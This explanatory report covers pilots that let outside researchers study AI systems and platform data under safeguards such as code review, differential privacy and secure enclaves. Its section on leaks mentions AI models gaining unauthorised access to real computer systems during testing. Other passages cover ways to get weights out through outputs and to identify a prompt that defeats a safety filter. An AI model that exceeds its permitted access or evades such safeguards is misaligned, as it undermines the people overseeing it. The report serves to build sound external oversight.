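# Pilots that gave outside researchers access to AI systems, and the safeguards they used

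## What outside access exposes and how it can be limited

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers. The company that trains a leading model usually keeps this file on its own servers and sells use of the model through a website or programming interface, which takes in text and returns text. Researchers, auditors and government institutes that want to know what the model can do, or whether it treats people fairly, depend on the company for access. Social media companies have similar control over their recommendation algorithms and their records of what users watched and clicked.

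Since 2022, a small number of pilot projects have tried to let outsiders study AI systems without giving them the systems themselves. Researchers have sent programs to run on a platform's private data, government institutes have tested unreleased models, and evaluators have worked inside a developer's offices. According to Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, such work otherwise usually requires lengthy legal agreements, a secure facility, or tight limits on the questions a researcher may ask.

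An outsider must see enough of an AI system to check it, but anything the outsider sees can leak. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) names the underlying causes. The copy problem is that people who receive information can usually do whatever they like with it, since no technical barrier stops them. The bundling problem is that the one fact a checker needs often comes attached to others, as when a customer in a bar proves her age by showing a whole driving licence, address included. A trusted third party can look on everyone's behalf, but this creates the recursive oversight problem, because the third party could also misuse what it learns. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) later added the edit problem, which is that the recipient cannot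 tell whether the holder altered the information before passing it on. For example, a company could, in principle, submit one model for testing and sell another.

### What can leak, and through whom

A developer's most valuable asset is usually the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests, and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. If an evaluator receives a copy, the evaluator, the cloud company hosting the test, or an intruder who breaks into either could leak it. Even if the developer never shares the weights, other outputs can help an outsider work them out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) observes that a small subset of the weights probably reveals little of importance, but that the products of weights and activations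 (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input) may let someone reconstruct the weights. It therefore argues that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect them.

Outside access can also expose a model's architecture (the number and size of its layers) and its serving code, the software that runs it for customers. An evaluator may be able to deduce the width of a model's internal layers from the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An evaluator who works for several companies may also take know-how from one to the next without meaning to, though Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors are the main worry, since developers regularly try to hire one another's researchers. The developer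 wants to hide its serving code, but the evaluator has to trust it, because software that nobody outside can inspect might copy the evaluator's data out of the protected environment, a risk that *Double Blind Evals* (2026) covers.

User data and training data contain information about people who never agreed to the research and will probably never hear of it. A researcher who downloads viewing records can lose or sell them, and even a published statistic can reveal information about an individual if it is fine-grained enough. Developers also worry that a detailed breakdown of their training data would show competitors how they selected and cleaned it.

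Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If the developer sees the questions, it can train the next model on them, either deliberately or through careless handling of logs, and that model's score will overstate its abilities. The questions may also be central to an auditing firm's business or, if they are a government's questions about biological weapons, sensitive for national security. Google DeepMind (2026) describes contracts and promises not to log prompts as the traditional protection. Both require the evaluator to trust the developer. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), existing methods protected evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

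Outside testing can also expose the dangerous capabilities of a model without safeguards. To find out what a model could do if misused, developers give testers a version without refusal training, or switch off the classifiers that block misuse. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use this version to help carry out a cyberattack, and that an honest one accumulates notes on how to defeat the safeguards, which would be useful to a thief. Harm can also occur without anyone acting in bad faith. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, because a misconfigured test environment at a third party left them a path to the internet. The models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards for the evaluation. Vendors are another route. In April 2026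 Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access, through a vendor's environment, to Mythos, a model it had released only to a small group of companies. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no compromise of its own systems.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much an arrangement puts at risk depends partly on how much of the system the outsider can see. Casper and colleagues describe the levels of access with three terms from software testing. With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word. With white-box access, the researcher can see and change everything inside the system, including its weights.

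Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit the politics of the person asking. With black-box access, she can ask the same question twice, once as a self-described conservative and once as a liberal, and compare the replies. This can reveal cases of pandering but can never show that none exist. Grey-box access lets her see that the probability of answering "yes" moved from, say, 55 to 70 per cent between the two versions, even if the printed answer stayed the same. With white-box access, she can record the model's activations and train a small classifier to predict from them which politics the user declared. If no classifier can do this, that is better evidence that the model will not pander in this way, though a failure may also mean that her classifier was poor. She can also alter the activations to see how this affects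 the answer, or retrain the model on new examples (fine-tuning) to bring out behaviour that normal use never shows.

The boundaries between access tiers are not quite settled. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data in the grey-box tier. Charnock and colleagues also class conversation with a model without safeguards as black-box, since the tester sees only text. The labels are therefore a poor guide to danger, because an evaluator who can only type to a model that refuses nothing arguably has a more dangerous tool than a researcher who reads the activations of the public version.

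Depth of access is the better guide to the risk that the model itself will be stolen. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving aside the cost of computing. Casper and colleagues propose a way around this called de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can indirectly run any white-box procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They say that designing an interface that is flexible enough for this and still secure is an open research problem.

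Besides depth, Charnock and colleagues count time and information about the model (its training data, its safeguards and the company's own test results) as dimensions of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" outside access without defining it in technical terms, but suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

### Structured access and structured transparency

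One of the two bodies of theory behind the pilots is structured access, which Shevlane (2022) describes in *Structured Access*. He argues that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let someone use the tool without giving them enough information to recreate it. This requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the system, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from escaping the use controls by building an altered copy. In his example, OpenAI's early handling of its GPT-3 language models, approved users reached the models through an interface and the company set conditions on the applications they built.

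Shevlane argues against simply withholding selected pieces of information, citing a failure at Microsoft. Researchers there worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not make the chatbot talk until they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete system. An interface gives the owner finer control over what users can do, and the owner can close it later. Shevlane already suggested that academics might remotely run interpretability tests, which examine how a model works inside, on a private model.

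Shevlane's framework concerns what people may do, while structured transparency, the framework of Trask and colleagues, concerns what they may know. Structured transparency breaks any exchange of information into five requirements. The examples below apply these requirements to outside evaluation, partly following Bluemke and colleagues.

| Requirement | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
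| Input privacy | A party can process information without being able to read it | A cloud server runs a test while its operator sees neither the weights nor the questions |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to the inputs | A researcher receives a platform-wide average that reveals no single user's history |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the inputs came from | An auditor gets proof that the model under test is the version on sale |
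| Output verification | The recipient can check how the result came about | A signed certificate shows that the agreed test code, unaltered, produced the score |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake can hold the exchange to its agreed purpose | A test starts only after both the company and the evaluator have approved it |

Trask and colleagues illustrate the five requirements with a letter. The envelope provides input privacy, and leaving private matters out of the text provides output privacy. The signature and wax seal provide the two kinds of verification, and a safe that only the recipient can open represents governance. Few arrangements need all five, and the requirements conflict with one another because a result that reveals almost nothing about its inputs is also hard to check.

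Technology helps least with the governance requirement. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the system's owner kept the right to refuse any question, and they suggest legislation as a backstop for research that an owner would rather not allow. Shevlane responds to the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands by saying that governments could regulate decisions about access or other bodies could take them over.

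### The controls in use

The pilots use a fairly small set of controls, usually several at once. Contracts and vetting determine who gets access and what they may disclose, as confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules do for financial auditors. With human review of code, someone on the owner's staff reads the researcher's program before it touches the real data. The researcher has often written it against a mock asset, an invented stand-in with the same format. Restricted operations limit the researcher to an allowlist of procedures. The company Tinfoil (2026), which sells protected computing, describes a harness from the think tank Pour Demain that permits activation capture, steering and a few other procedures. Isolated hardware chiefly means the secure enclave, a processor mode that encrypts memory so that the machine's operator cannot read what runs there. An enclave can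 also issue an attestation, a signed report of which software it is running. Limits on outputs, or egress control, set what may leave the protected environment and how much, sometimes with differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to results. Physical presence means the evaluator works on the developer's premises and machines, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. Redaction removes sensitive passages from documents before the evaluator reads them, or from the evaluator's report before the public does.

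Each of these controls has a weakness. A contract lets a developer penalize a leak but not undo it. Redaction works poorly when sensitive and useful information are hard to separate. Trask and colleagues give the example of an MRI scan, from which it is hard to strip personal information without spoiling it for cancer research. On-site work depends on visitors following the rules, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether a company could enforce its rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on employees without some outside legal structure. Most of the controls also take up developer staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as an obstacle alongside security.

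### How much an output can carry

Limits on outputs can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose an evaluator puts 1,200 questions to a model inside a protected environment and takes away only the number of correct answers. That number can have 1,201 values, from 0 to 1,200, so it carries at most log₂ 1,201, or about 10 bits. If she takes away a right-or-wrong mark for each question, the maximum rises to 1,200 bits. A researcher who studies the model's internals wants much more data. One activation vector, the list of numbers that a single layer computes for a single token (a word or part of a word), might contain 6,144 numbers of sixteen bits each. That is 98,304 bits, roughly 9,600 times as much as the count of correct answers.

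These figures are upper limits on what each output can reveal, and the actual leakage may be much smaller. Scores tend to cluster, so a count usually gives the evaluator less than 10 bits of information, and the numbers in an activation vector are far from independent of one another. An honest test of either kind may reveal almost nothing about the weights.

The limits matter more if the code is written to steal the model's weights. A program that can read the weights could return a piece of them in place of the true result. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each, or 1.6 trillion bits in all, extracting every weight disguised as test scores would take more than 150 billion runs. Disguising the weights as activation vectors would take about 16 million vectors, the output of one layer for 16 million tokens, and some interpretability studies routinely collect more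 than that. For this case, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes an interface that exposes analytical signals but no raw parameters, followed by an egress stage that limits how much anyone could extract.

Limiting how much data can leave the system protects a model's weights, which are large, better than it protects small pieces of sensitive information. For example, ten bits are enough to identify which of a thousand candidate prompts defeats a safety filter.

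## Reviewed queries on private data: LinkedIn, Dailymotion and EleutherAI

The earliest pilots used private records of what people had seen online, so even a short answer to a researcher's question could have exposed someone. The work grew out of a terrorist attack on 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. A New Zealand government report found that online content had helped to radicalise him. Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, and the French president Emmanuel Macron responded with the Christchurch Call, an agreement under which governments and technology companies committed, among other things, to review how algorithms may steer users towards violent extremist material. This history comes from *OpenMined*, a profile on the UK government's website written in the voice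 of OpenMined, the nonprofit that built the pilot's software.

Outsiders could do little to check that commitment because the companies held the records. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a report for the Global Partnership on AI, describes a year of talks with several companies, often with governments as intermediaries, about running a study inside a platform. In September 2022 the Christchurch Call launched its Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter agreed to help OpenMined develop free tools for independent research, and Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined.

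OpenMined lists deployments at only two platforms: Dailymotion, a French video site, and LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network. Four external researchers had sent queries to them by the time the first phase ended in November 2023, about fourteen months after the launch. Twitter was a founding partner but is not on the list. RNZ (2022) reported that Twitter's legal and policy chief, Vijaya Gadde, praised the project at the launch as a way to study algorithms while protecting people's data. Elon Musk bought Twitter the following month and dismissed Gadde, along with people from the team that worked on machine-learning ethics and transparency. According to the NZ Herald, the entire team that New Zealand's government had planned to work with was gone. In 2023 Bluemke and colleagues still expected audits at Twitter and Microsoft, and Beers and Toner mention a "similar" collaboration with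 Twitter but give no details.

### From mock data to a released result

An auditor can usually take a copy of a company's system, visit the company, or use an interface the company built for audits. The *OpenMined* profile describes drawbacks of all three. A copy takes computing power and engineering time to run, and it may come to differ from the version in use. A visitor depends on the owner's rules and resources, and a purpose-built interface answers only the kinds of question the company chose to support. OpenMined's alternative is PySyft, a free software library for Python. The company installs a PySyft server on its own cloud account and loads the private data onto it, and the researcher sends code to the server from her own computer.

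Beers and Toner describe how Dailymotion uploaded a dataset that connected each video's ID, title and tags to a measure of how strongly the company's algorithm recommended the video. Dailymotion also gave the researchers a mock asset, in which an entry might have a nonsense title, the tag "football" and a random recommendation level. From these entries a researcher can learn which columns exist and write her analysis in familiar tools. If the program has a bug, it will usually fail on the mock data, before anyone at the company has spent time on it. Mock data is less useful for finding quirks in the real records. If a tenth of the real titles were blank, for instance, she might only find out from a strange result.

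The researchers then proposed to study whether Dailymotion's algorithms amplified suggestive videos. They submitted their code with an explanation of exactly how it would answer the question. The server alerts the owner to each submission, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or turn it down. Dailymotion approved this one. The server ran the code on the real data, and the researchers received the result but never saw the underlying entries. The owner can review submissions at its own pace, so researchers cannot know how long an answer will take.

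LinkedIn's dataset was larger, at about 70 million rows. Each row recorded the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, a project that develops open-source software for differential privacy. LinkedIn required the researchers to use OpenDP's software in their queries, and its data managers set the privacy budget.

### Differential privacy on a simple count

LinkedIn wanted more than a reviewer because two queries that separately reveal nothing about any individual can do so together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher asks how many users in a small town saw a certain post, and the answer is 1,000. She asks again, this time leaving out users with a particular job title, which she knows only one woman in the town has. The answer is 999, so she learns that this woman saw the post. A reviewer who read the two programs a week apart could easily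 approve both.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. A randomised calculation M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's presence can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. For a count, the usual method is to publish the true count plus a random number x from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

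p(x) = (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), with b = Δ/ε.

The sensitivity Δ is the most that one person's data can change the true answer. Adding or removing one person changes a count of people by at most 1, so b = 1/ε.

With ε at 0.5, b is 2. The noise exceeds a given size t with probability e^(−t/b), so 95 per cent of the time the published figure will be within 6 of the truth, between 994 and 1,006. An error that small hardly matters to someone studying the town, but it hides whether the woman was counted. An observer who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that she was among the 1,000 could become at most 62 per cent sure either way after seeing the published count.

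Without a limit, a researcher could ask the same question many times and average the answers to cancel out the noise. Each answer adds to the privacy loss, so the owner sets a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε. With a budget of 1 and twenty questions, each question gets an ε of 0.05, and the 95 per cent range grows to 60 either way. A count of 1,000 is still usable, but a count of 15 is not. This is a problem for a project that began with extremist content, since few people may have seen any one extremist video.

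The owner must also decide what counts as one person's records. Each row in LinkedIn's data was a session, and a regular user has many sessions. If the noise is only large enough to hide one row, someone with 40 rows gets much less protection than ε indicates. Hiding all 40 requires a Δ of 40, which at an ε of 0.5 widens the 95 per cent range to 240 either way.

In their accounts of the pilot, OpenMined, OpenDP, and Beers and Toner do not give the value of ε or say whether the noise protected individual rows or whole users. Without both, nobody can judge how strong the protection was or how much the noise reduced the accuracy of the findings. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies disclose too little about their settings, and that ε values span a wider range in industry than in academic research. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*,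 by a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, puts projects that publish their parameters in the main list and those that only mention using the technique at the end.

It is also unclear how much of the process was automatic. According to the *OpenMined* profile, the software offered manual differential privacy for organisations new to the technique, and an automated version for greater scale. OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft* explains that in the manual version the researcher can write the noise into her own program, the owner sets a budget, and both sides must track how much of it she has used. An automated server can do this tracking, which removes one task from the reviewer. The profile describes the pilot's budget as automatically enforced, while OpenDP describes researchers implementing the private queries themselves. The two descriptions are compatible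 if the researchers added the noise and the server tracked the budget, but neither source says this explicitly.

### What the four researchers asked

The first researcher collected descriptive statistics from both platforms for the others to build on. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, which summarises the pilot's technical report, the researchers then studied how LinkedIn's algorithms distribute job postings across industries, how different Dailymotion algorithms handle suggestive videos, and how evenly the two platforms spread recommendations.

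On Dailymotion, the top 10 per cent of videos received 75 per cent of recommendations, while LinkedIn's distribution was more even. The two results may not measure quite the same thing, because LinkedIn's data included only the top-ranked post of each session, while Dailymotion's data rated how strongly the algorithm recommended each video.

The researchers also found that Dailymotion's algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. This finding depends on the videos' suggestiveness scores, and Beers and Toner do not explain who assigned them or how. If Dailymotion's own classifier produced the scores, a flaw in the classifier could distort the audit's results, and researchers who could not watch a sample of the scored videos would have trouble noticing.

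The researchers could not browse the data. Someone with the raw data might scroll through a few hundred rows, notice something odd and follow it up, but in the pilot every follow-up required another program, another review and, where differential privacy applied, more of the privacy budget. This suits researchers who already know what they are looking for. Logs also cannot show what would have happened under a different algorithm. To find out whether recommendations push people towards extreme material, a company could show randomly chosen users a different feed and compare what they go on to watch. That would mean changing the live system, and the pilot gave researchers only records of its past behaviour. A table of top-ranked LinkedIn posts also could not show how one person's viewing changed over months, which is closer to what happened in the Christchurch case. The technical report suggests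 studying how content spreads between platforms and adding other data sources to understand real-world effects.

It is hard to establish how much work the reviews took. Beers and Toner report that the arrangement avoided extensive legal review and was far less burdensome for both sides, but OpenMined has not published how many hours the companies' staff spent or how many submissions they refused. OpenMined's own staff also helped, and at the time of the profile, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without their help.

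### A search through training data

In 2024, OpenMined tried the same workflow on a different asset with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group known for its open language models. Bejan and Huebner (2024), in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, aimed to show that an outside evaluator could check a private training dataset for dangerous biological knowledge without being able to read it.

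EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted more than 200,000 documents. They came from Falcon-RefinedWeb, a collection of web text; OpenOrca, a set of example instructions and answers; and a non-public dataset supplied by the UK AI Safety Institute. The non-public dataset was rich in information about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which were chosen as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. The evaluator wrote a search program using mock data and submitted it to EleutherAI, which reviewed the code and ran it.

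The program ranked documents by a standard keyword score, TF-IDF. The score multiplies how often a word occurs in a document by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every document scores zero, and a rare word that one document uses repeatedly scores high. EleutherAI compared the results with the documents it already knew to be relevant:

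| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |
| "influenza" | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |

Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found. The search for "subtilis" worked well, probably because the name has few variants. Only about one in nine of the documents returned for "RSV" was relevant, and the search missed two in five of those it should have found. EleutherAI notes that missed documents matter because a large model can learn from just a few of them. But its stated goal was to find out whether the material was there at all, and even a poor search can show that it was. A search that misses 40 per cent of the relevant documents would be less reliable for showing that the material was absent.

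The evaluator could not have produced this table alone, because calculating precision and recall requires knowing which documents are relevant. EleutherAI therefore recommends that evaluators measure their method's performance before they run it remotely. EleutherAI staff also did more than approve code. They inspected the roughly 60 documents that the search flagged and released only a summary. This is a sensible precaution for a real developer, since the flagged documents might be dangerous or confidential, but it prevents the evaluator from seeing why the search went wrong or whether a document that the developer calls a false alarm really is one. EleutherAI suggests that developers could release small samples. It also says that how an evaluator can be confident that the code ran as agreed on the promised data is an unsolved problem.

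### Privacy, security and intellectual property as barriers

The *OpenMined* profile concludes from the Christchurch pilot that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems. Beers and Toner make the slightly weaker claim that owners can no longer use these concerns as conclusive excuses.

The claim has some support on privacy, because LinkedIn let outsiders compute statistics over about 70 million rows of real user activity without giving anyone a copy. A platform that cites privacy when refusing to answer even broad statistical questions now has to explain why it cannot do the same. But this applies only to questions whose answers are averages or counts over many people.

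The case that these safeguards protect intellectual property is weaker, because differential privacy hides information about individuals but does not protect a company's secrets. Noise that hides one viewer would still reveal that a tenth of Dailymotion's videos get three quarters of its recommendations. If Dailymotion had considered that figure a trade secret, it would have had to refuse the query. The companies' secrets were safe because the companies could refuse any query, which seriously limits an audit. Beers and Toner point to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed American law that would make social media companies provide data for projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. If companies could not refuse projects under such a law, they would need another way to protect their secrets.

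Code review also gets harder as more people use the system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four researchers submit 50 programs each and that each program takes an hour to check. A company could manage those 200 hours. With 500 researchers, the reviews would take 25,000 hours, or about a dozen people working full-time who understand both the data and the ways a program can leak it. Automated differential privacy would do some of this work for simple statistics, but not for an analysis like EleutherAI's, where a person has to judge whether a flagged document is safe to describe.

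Reviewers can also miss hidden data. A program that appears to return an average could hide a user's ID number in the later decimal places. Correctly applied noise would scramble those digits, but if the researcher's own program adds the noise, the reviewer has to check that code as well. Testing the security claim would require someone to try to sneak data past the reviewers, and neither OpenMined nor EleutherAI reports such an attempt. The four invited researchers had no reason to steal data, so their work is not much of a substitute for that test.

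Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the software. OpenMined wrote the government-hosted profile and the summary of the technical report, and two of that report's four authors, Jack Bandy and Dave Buckley, have also co-written OpenMined's technical posts. So has Irina Bejan, who wrote up the EleutherAI demonstration with Curtis Huebner. OpenDP supplied the differential privacy software. Beers and Toner are at Georgetown University, but for the pilot they cite the technical report and OpenMined's posts. A detailed account from LinkedIn or Dailymotion of what resources the reviews took and what their staff refused would be more useful than another description of the workflow.

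The researcher has to trust the owner. A company could delete awkward logs before loading the data, and it reads every question in advance. Beers and Toner describe possible future versions that would detect deleted logs, and features in development that would keep the researcher's code private. Private code would let her ask questions without warning the company, but the company would have to rely on automatic limits on the program's output instead of reading the program before running it.

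## Evaluations in secure enclaves: GPT-2 in 2024 and Gemini in 2026

Staff at LinkedIn and Dailymotion read every program before it ran, so they saw the researchers' questions, but this did the researchers little harm. Revealing questions is riskier for safety evaluators, because their tests work only while the questions stay secret. In 2024 and 2026, OpenMined and several partners tried a way to hide both the questions and the system under study. They put the developer's model and the evaluator's questions in a secure enclave, which was meant to keep each side from seeing the other's material.

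### Benchmark contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. If the questions get into a model's training data, which researchers call benchmark contamination, the score reflects memory as well as ability. For example, a model that can answer 60 per cent of the questions, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 per cent. On a safety test, contamination makes a model look safer than it is, since it may have learned to refuse the test's exact requests but still comply when they are reworded.

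Prompts sent through a company's ordinary interface reach its servers as plain text, so contamination can happen by accident. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the 2026 test, cites research that found leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. That figure may overstate the original finding. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of the participants' accounts, the original paper's abstract mentions "substantial instances" of misuse in mathematical reasoning but gives no fraction. Later research found that contamination inflates scores more when more material leaks and when models are larger.

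Keeping the questions secret would not stop a company from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score, unless the evaluator settled in advance which version would count. *Double Blind Evals* mentions a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and published the best result. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta.

Evaluators could avoid contamination by running the model on their own computers, but that requires the weights. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. Alternatively, a trusted third party could hold the questions. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests submitted models on datasets it keeps private, according to MeriTalk's *NIST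 Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. This requires everyone to trust NIST, which may be acceptable for questions about genomics but less so for another government's questions about weapons. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft, the software from the LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilot.

### Keys, measurements and the signed report

A cloud provider that rents a computer to a company could read the company's data in the machine's memory, or it could run a different program from the one the company asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* calls protection against the first risk privacy and protection against the second veracity. An enclave offers both by keeping certain keys inside the processor, where the provider's software cannot read them.

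The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key and a matching public key. Only the chip can sign a message with its private key, but anyone can check the signature with the public key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for each public key, so outsiders can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, a valid signature no longer proves that the chip is genuine.

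The chip encrypts everything an enclave holds in memory with a different key, which it generates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. A technician who removed the memory modules or copied the disk would find only scrambled data.

Encryption alone does not reveal what the enclave's software will do with the data. For this the machine keeps a record of the software as it loads, which happens in layers: firmware, then the core of the operating system, then a launcher, then the application. Before each layer hands over control, it computes a hash of the next. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. The machine adds each hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If R is the register's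 value, L the next layer and H the hash function, the usual rule is

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(L)),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Every value depends on all the values before it, so the final one matches expectations only if every layer was the expected one and loaded in the expected order. An altered operating system cannot hide itself, because its hash entered the register before it began to run.

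The chip then signs a report containing these measurements, and this signed report is the attestation. An outsider checks it before sending her data, because she can't get the data back if she discovers a mismatch afterward. She includes a random number in her request and checks that the report contains it, since otherwise the operator could show her an old report from before it altered the software. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. She encrypts her data with this key so that only that enclave can open it.

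She also needs to know which measurements to expect. A hash that matches yesterday's shows that the software has not changed, but not what the software is. With reproducible builds, the developers publish the source code and anyone who compiles it gets a bit-for-bit identical file, so she can compute the expected hash herself or rely on someone who has. One honest person who rebuilds the software and gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

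Users still have to trust Intel or AMD, because the processor's lowest layers of code are closed and nobody outside can rebuild them. The attestation also identifies the software without showing whether it is safe, so somebody still has to read the software and decide whether it is acceptable. *Double Blind Evals* gives the example of an enclave that allows remote login, through which an administrator could change the program after the attestation report went out. With a well-chosen system, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection.

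The safeguards described so far protect one customer from a cloud provider, but a secret test of a secret model has to protect two customers from each other. *Double Blind Evals* starts from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them launches an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two balances, outputs the name of the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the attestation and send their balances. This works because the program itself contains no secrets.

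### The GPT-2 rehearsal

The 2024 test resembled the millionaires' case. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an experiment by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. It tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation that would use a private asset from each. GPT-2, an old and freely available language model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology problems, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

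Anthropic and the institute each ran a PySyft server on its own cluster, holding its asset and a mock version of it. The enclave was a third machine, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its processor used AMD's enclave technology, SEV-SNP, and its graphics chip was an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection. Language models need a GPU to run at a useful speed, so an enclave with only an ordinary processor would have been too slow. Attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the signed reports.

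The workflow was the same as in the Dailymotion pilot, except that staff at two organisations had to approve the researcher's code and its rules on who would get the results. The servers then sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted channels. The enclave ran the code, and the researcher who had started the process received the output. The enclave then shut down and erased the remaining data.

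Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, computing and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 per cent. Trask and colleagues regard this part as an engineering matter and the much longer time people took as the real finding. But the timing leaves out setting up the clusters and changing firewall rules. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* also does not give the time each organisation needed to get permission to take part, although it lists that among the things to measure. Half an hour is therefore the low end, especially as this was a tiny test of public material that nobody had to protect.

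The test also let the researcher see GPT-2's full architecture, because the approved code had to refer to the model's parts. This did not matter for a public model, but a developer would want to keep a private model's architecture secret. Trask and colleagues propose that future software let researchers describe operations on a model without learning its structure. They also ask for a simpler sign that everything is in order, like the padlock a web browser shows for an encrypted connection, because participants had to deal with so much technical detail during the call.

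*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* gives no result for GPT-2, and five questions were almost certainly too few to produce a meaningful one. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 test had not reached the main goal, which was for two organisations to trust an enclave with assets they really wanted to protect.

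### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the secret prompts

Google DeepMind supplied a real private model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the summer of 2026. Google sold access to the model but had never released its weights. *Double Blind Evals* calls it "frontier-class", which is generous for a small model that was about a year old. According to MINT Research, it was the fastest and cheapest model in its family when Google made it generally available in July 2025.

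The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of leading AI companies. Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, launched it in January (Fortune, 2026). AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve to replace ones that become known, and AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had processed. These prompts covered chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In a separate run, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out harmful content specific to Singapore.

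The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* has seven steps.

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the inference code, which is the program that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and any scoring code. They agree to work together.
2. One of them launches and pays for an enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed report.
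4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party uploads a mock version of its asset for the other to write against. They can skip this when the model has a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its real asset and its code, with parts of the code blacked out if it wishes.
6. Each party reads what it can see of the other's code, along with a signed statement that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, and approves it.
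7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever the parties chose in advance.

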